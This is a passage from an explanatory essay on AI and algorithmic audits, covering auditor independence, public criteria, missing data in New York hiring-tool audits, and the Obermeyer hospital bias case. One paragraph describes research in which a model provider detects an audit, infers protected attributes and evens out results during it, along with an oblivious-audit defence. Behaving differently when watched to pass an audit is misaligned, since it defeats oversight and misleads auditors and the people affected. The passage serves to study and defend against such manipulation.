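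This is strong evidence that certificates and rotation rules can fail when the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could apply the Gujarat reforms to AI audits by assigning auditors, collecting fees centrally and having a second team repeat some of the work. These reforms would protect measurements better than they would protect severity ratings, because no instrument can show which rating is right.

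Public criteria, such as those of Lam and colleagues, leave an auditor less room to favor a client. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's hiring rules let the auditor decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Netherlands Court of Audit used a published framework to examine nine government algorithms, and six failed. But the German Marshall Fund warns that a standard can limit improvement, because companies have little reason to do better than the audit requires.

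A wider audit scope makes it harder to advertise a narrow test as proof that a whole system is safe, if the audited organization can't veto the scope. Complaint channels can expose a bad audit afterward, but only if complaints reach someone who can act on them. In New York, 75% of the test calls in the state's review of the hiring law went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper.

### Do companies game AI audits?

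There is little direct evidence that companies manipulate AI audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions the worry that auditors might select data or models that produce favorable results. It also cites an earlier collection of 13 New York audit reports in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Manipulation could produce that pattern, but so could fair tools or employers choosing not to publish bad results. The Gujarat auditors were caught because their readings clustered just inside the limit. Gerchick and colleagues have published their data on 116 audits, so researchers could check whether impact ratios cluster just above 0.80 in the same way.

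Missing data can hide a problem even if nobody cheats. Suppose an employer's tool passes 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.80. It also passes 10 of another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's pass rate would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below the 0.80 benchmark once they allowed for missing data. An auditor should report the range of possible ratios as well as the single ratio calculated from the known data.

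Computer scientists have shown that companies can manipulate audits. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, explain that a company can often tell when an audit is happening, infer people's sex or race, and even out its results between groups during the audit. Their defence requires the company to give answers for a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use, which makes manipulation easier to detect afterwards. The defence worked in experiments, but these don't show how often real companies cheat. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that resist advanced manipulation as an open problem.

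Defences like these wouldn't have exposed the hospital algorithm, because it gave its ordinary answers and the fault was in the target it predicted. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer cooperated voluntarily, and the researchers could not have forced it to change anything.
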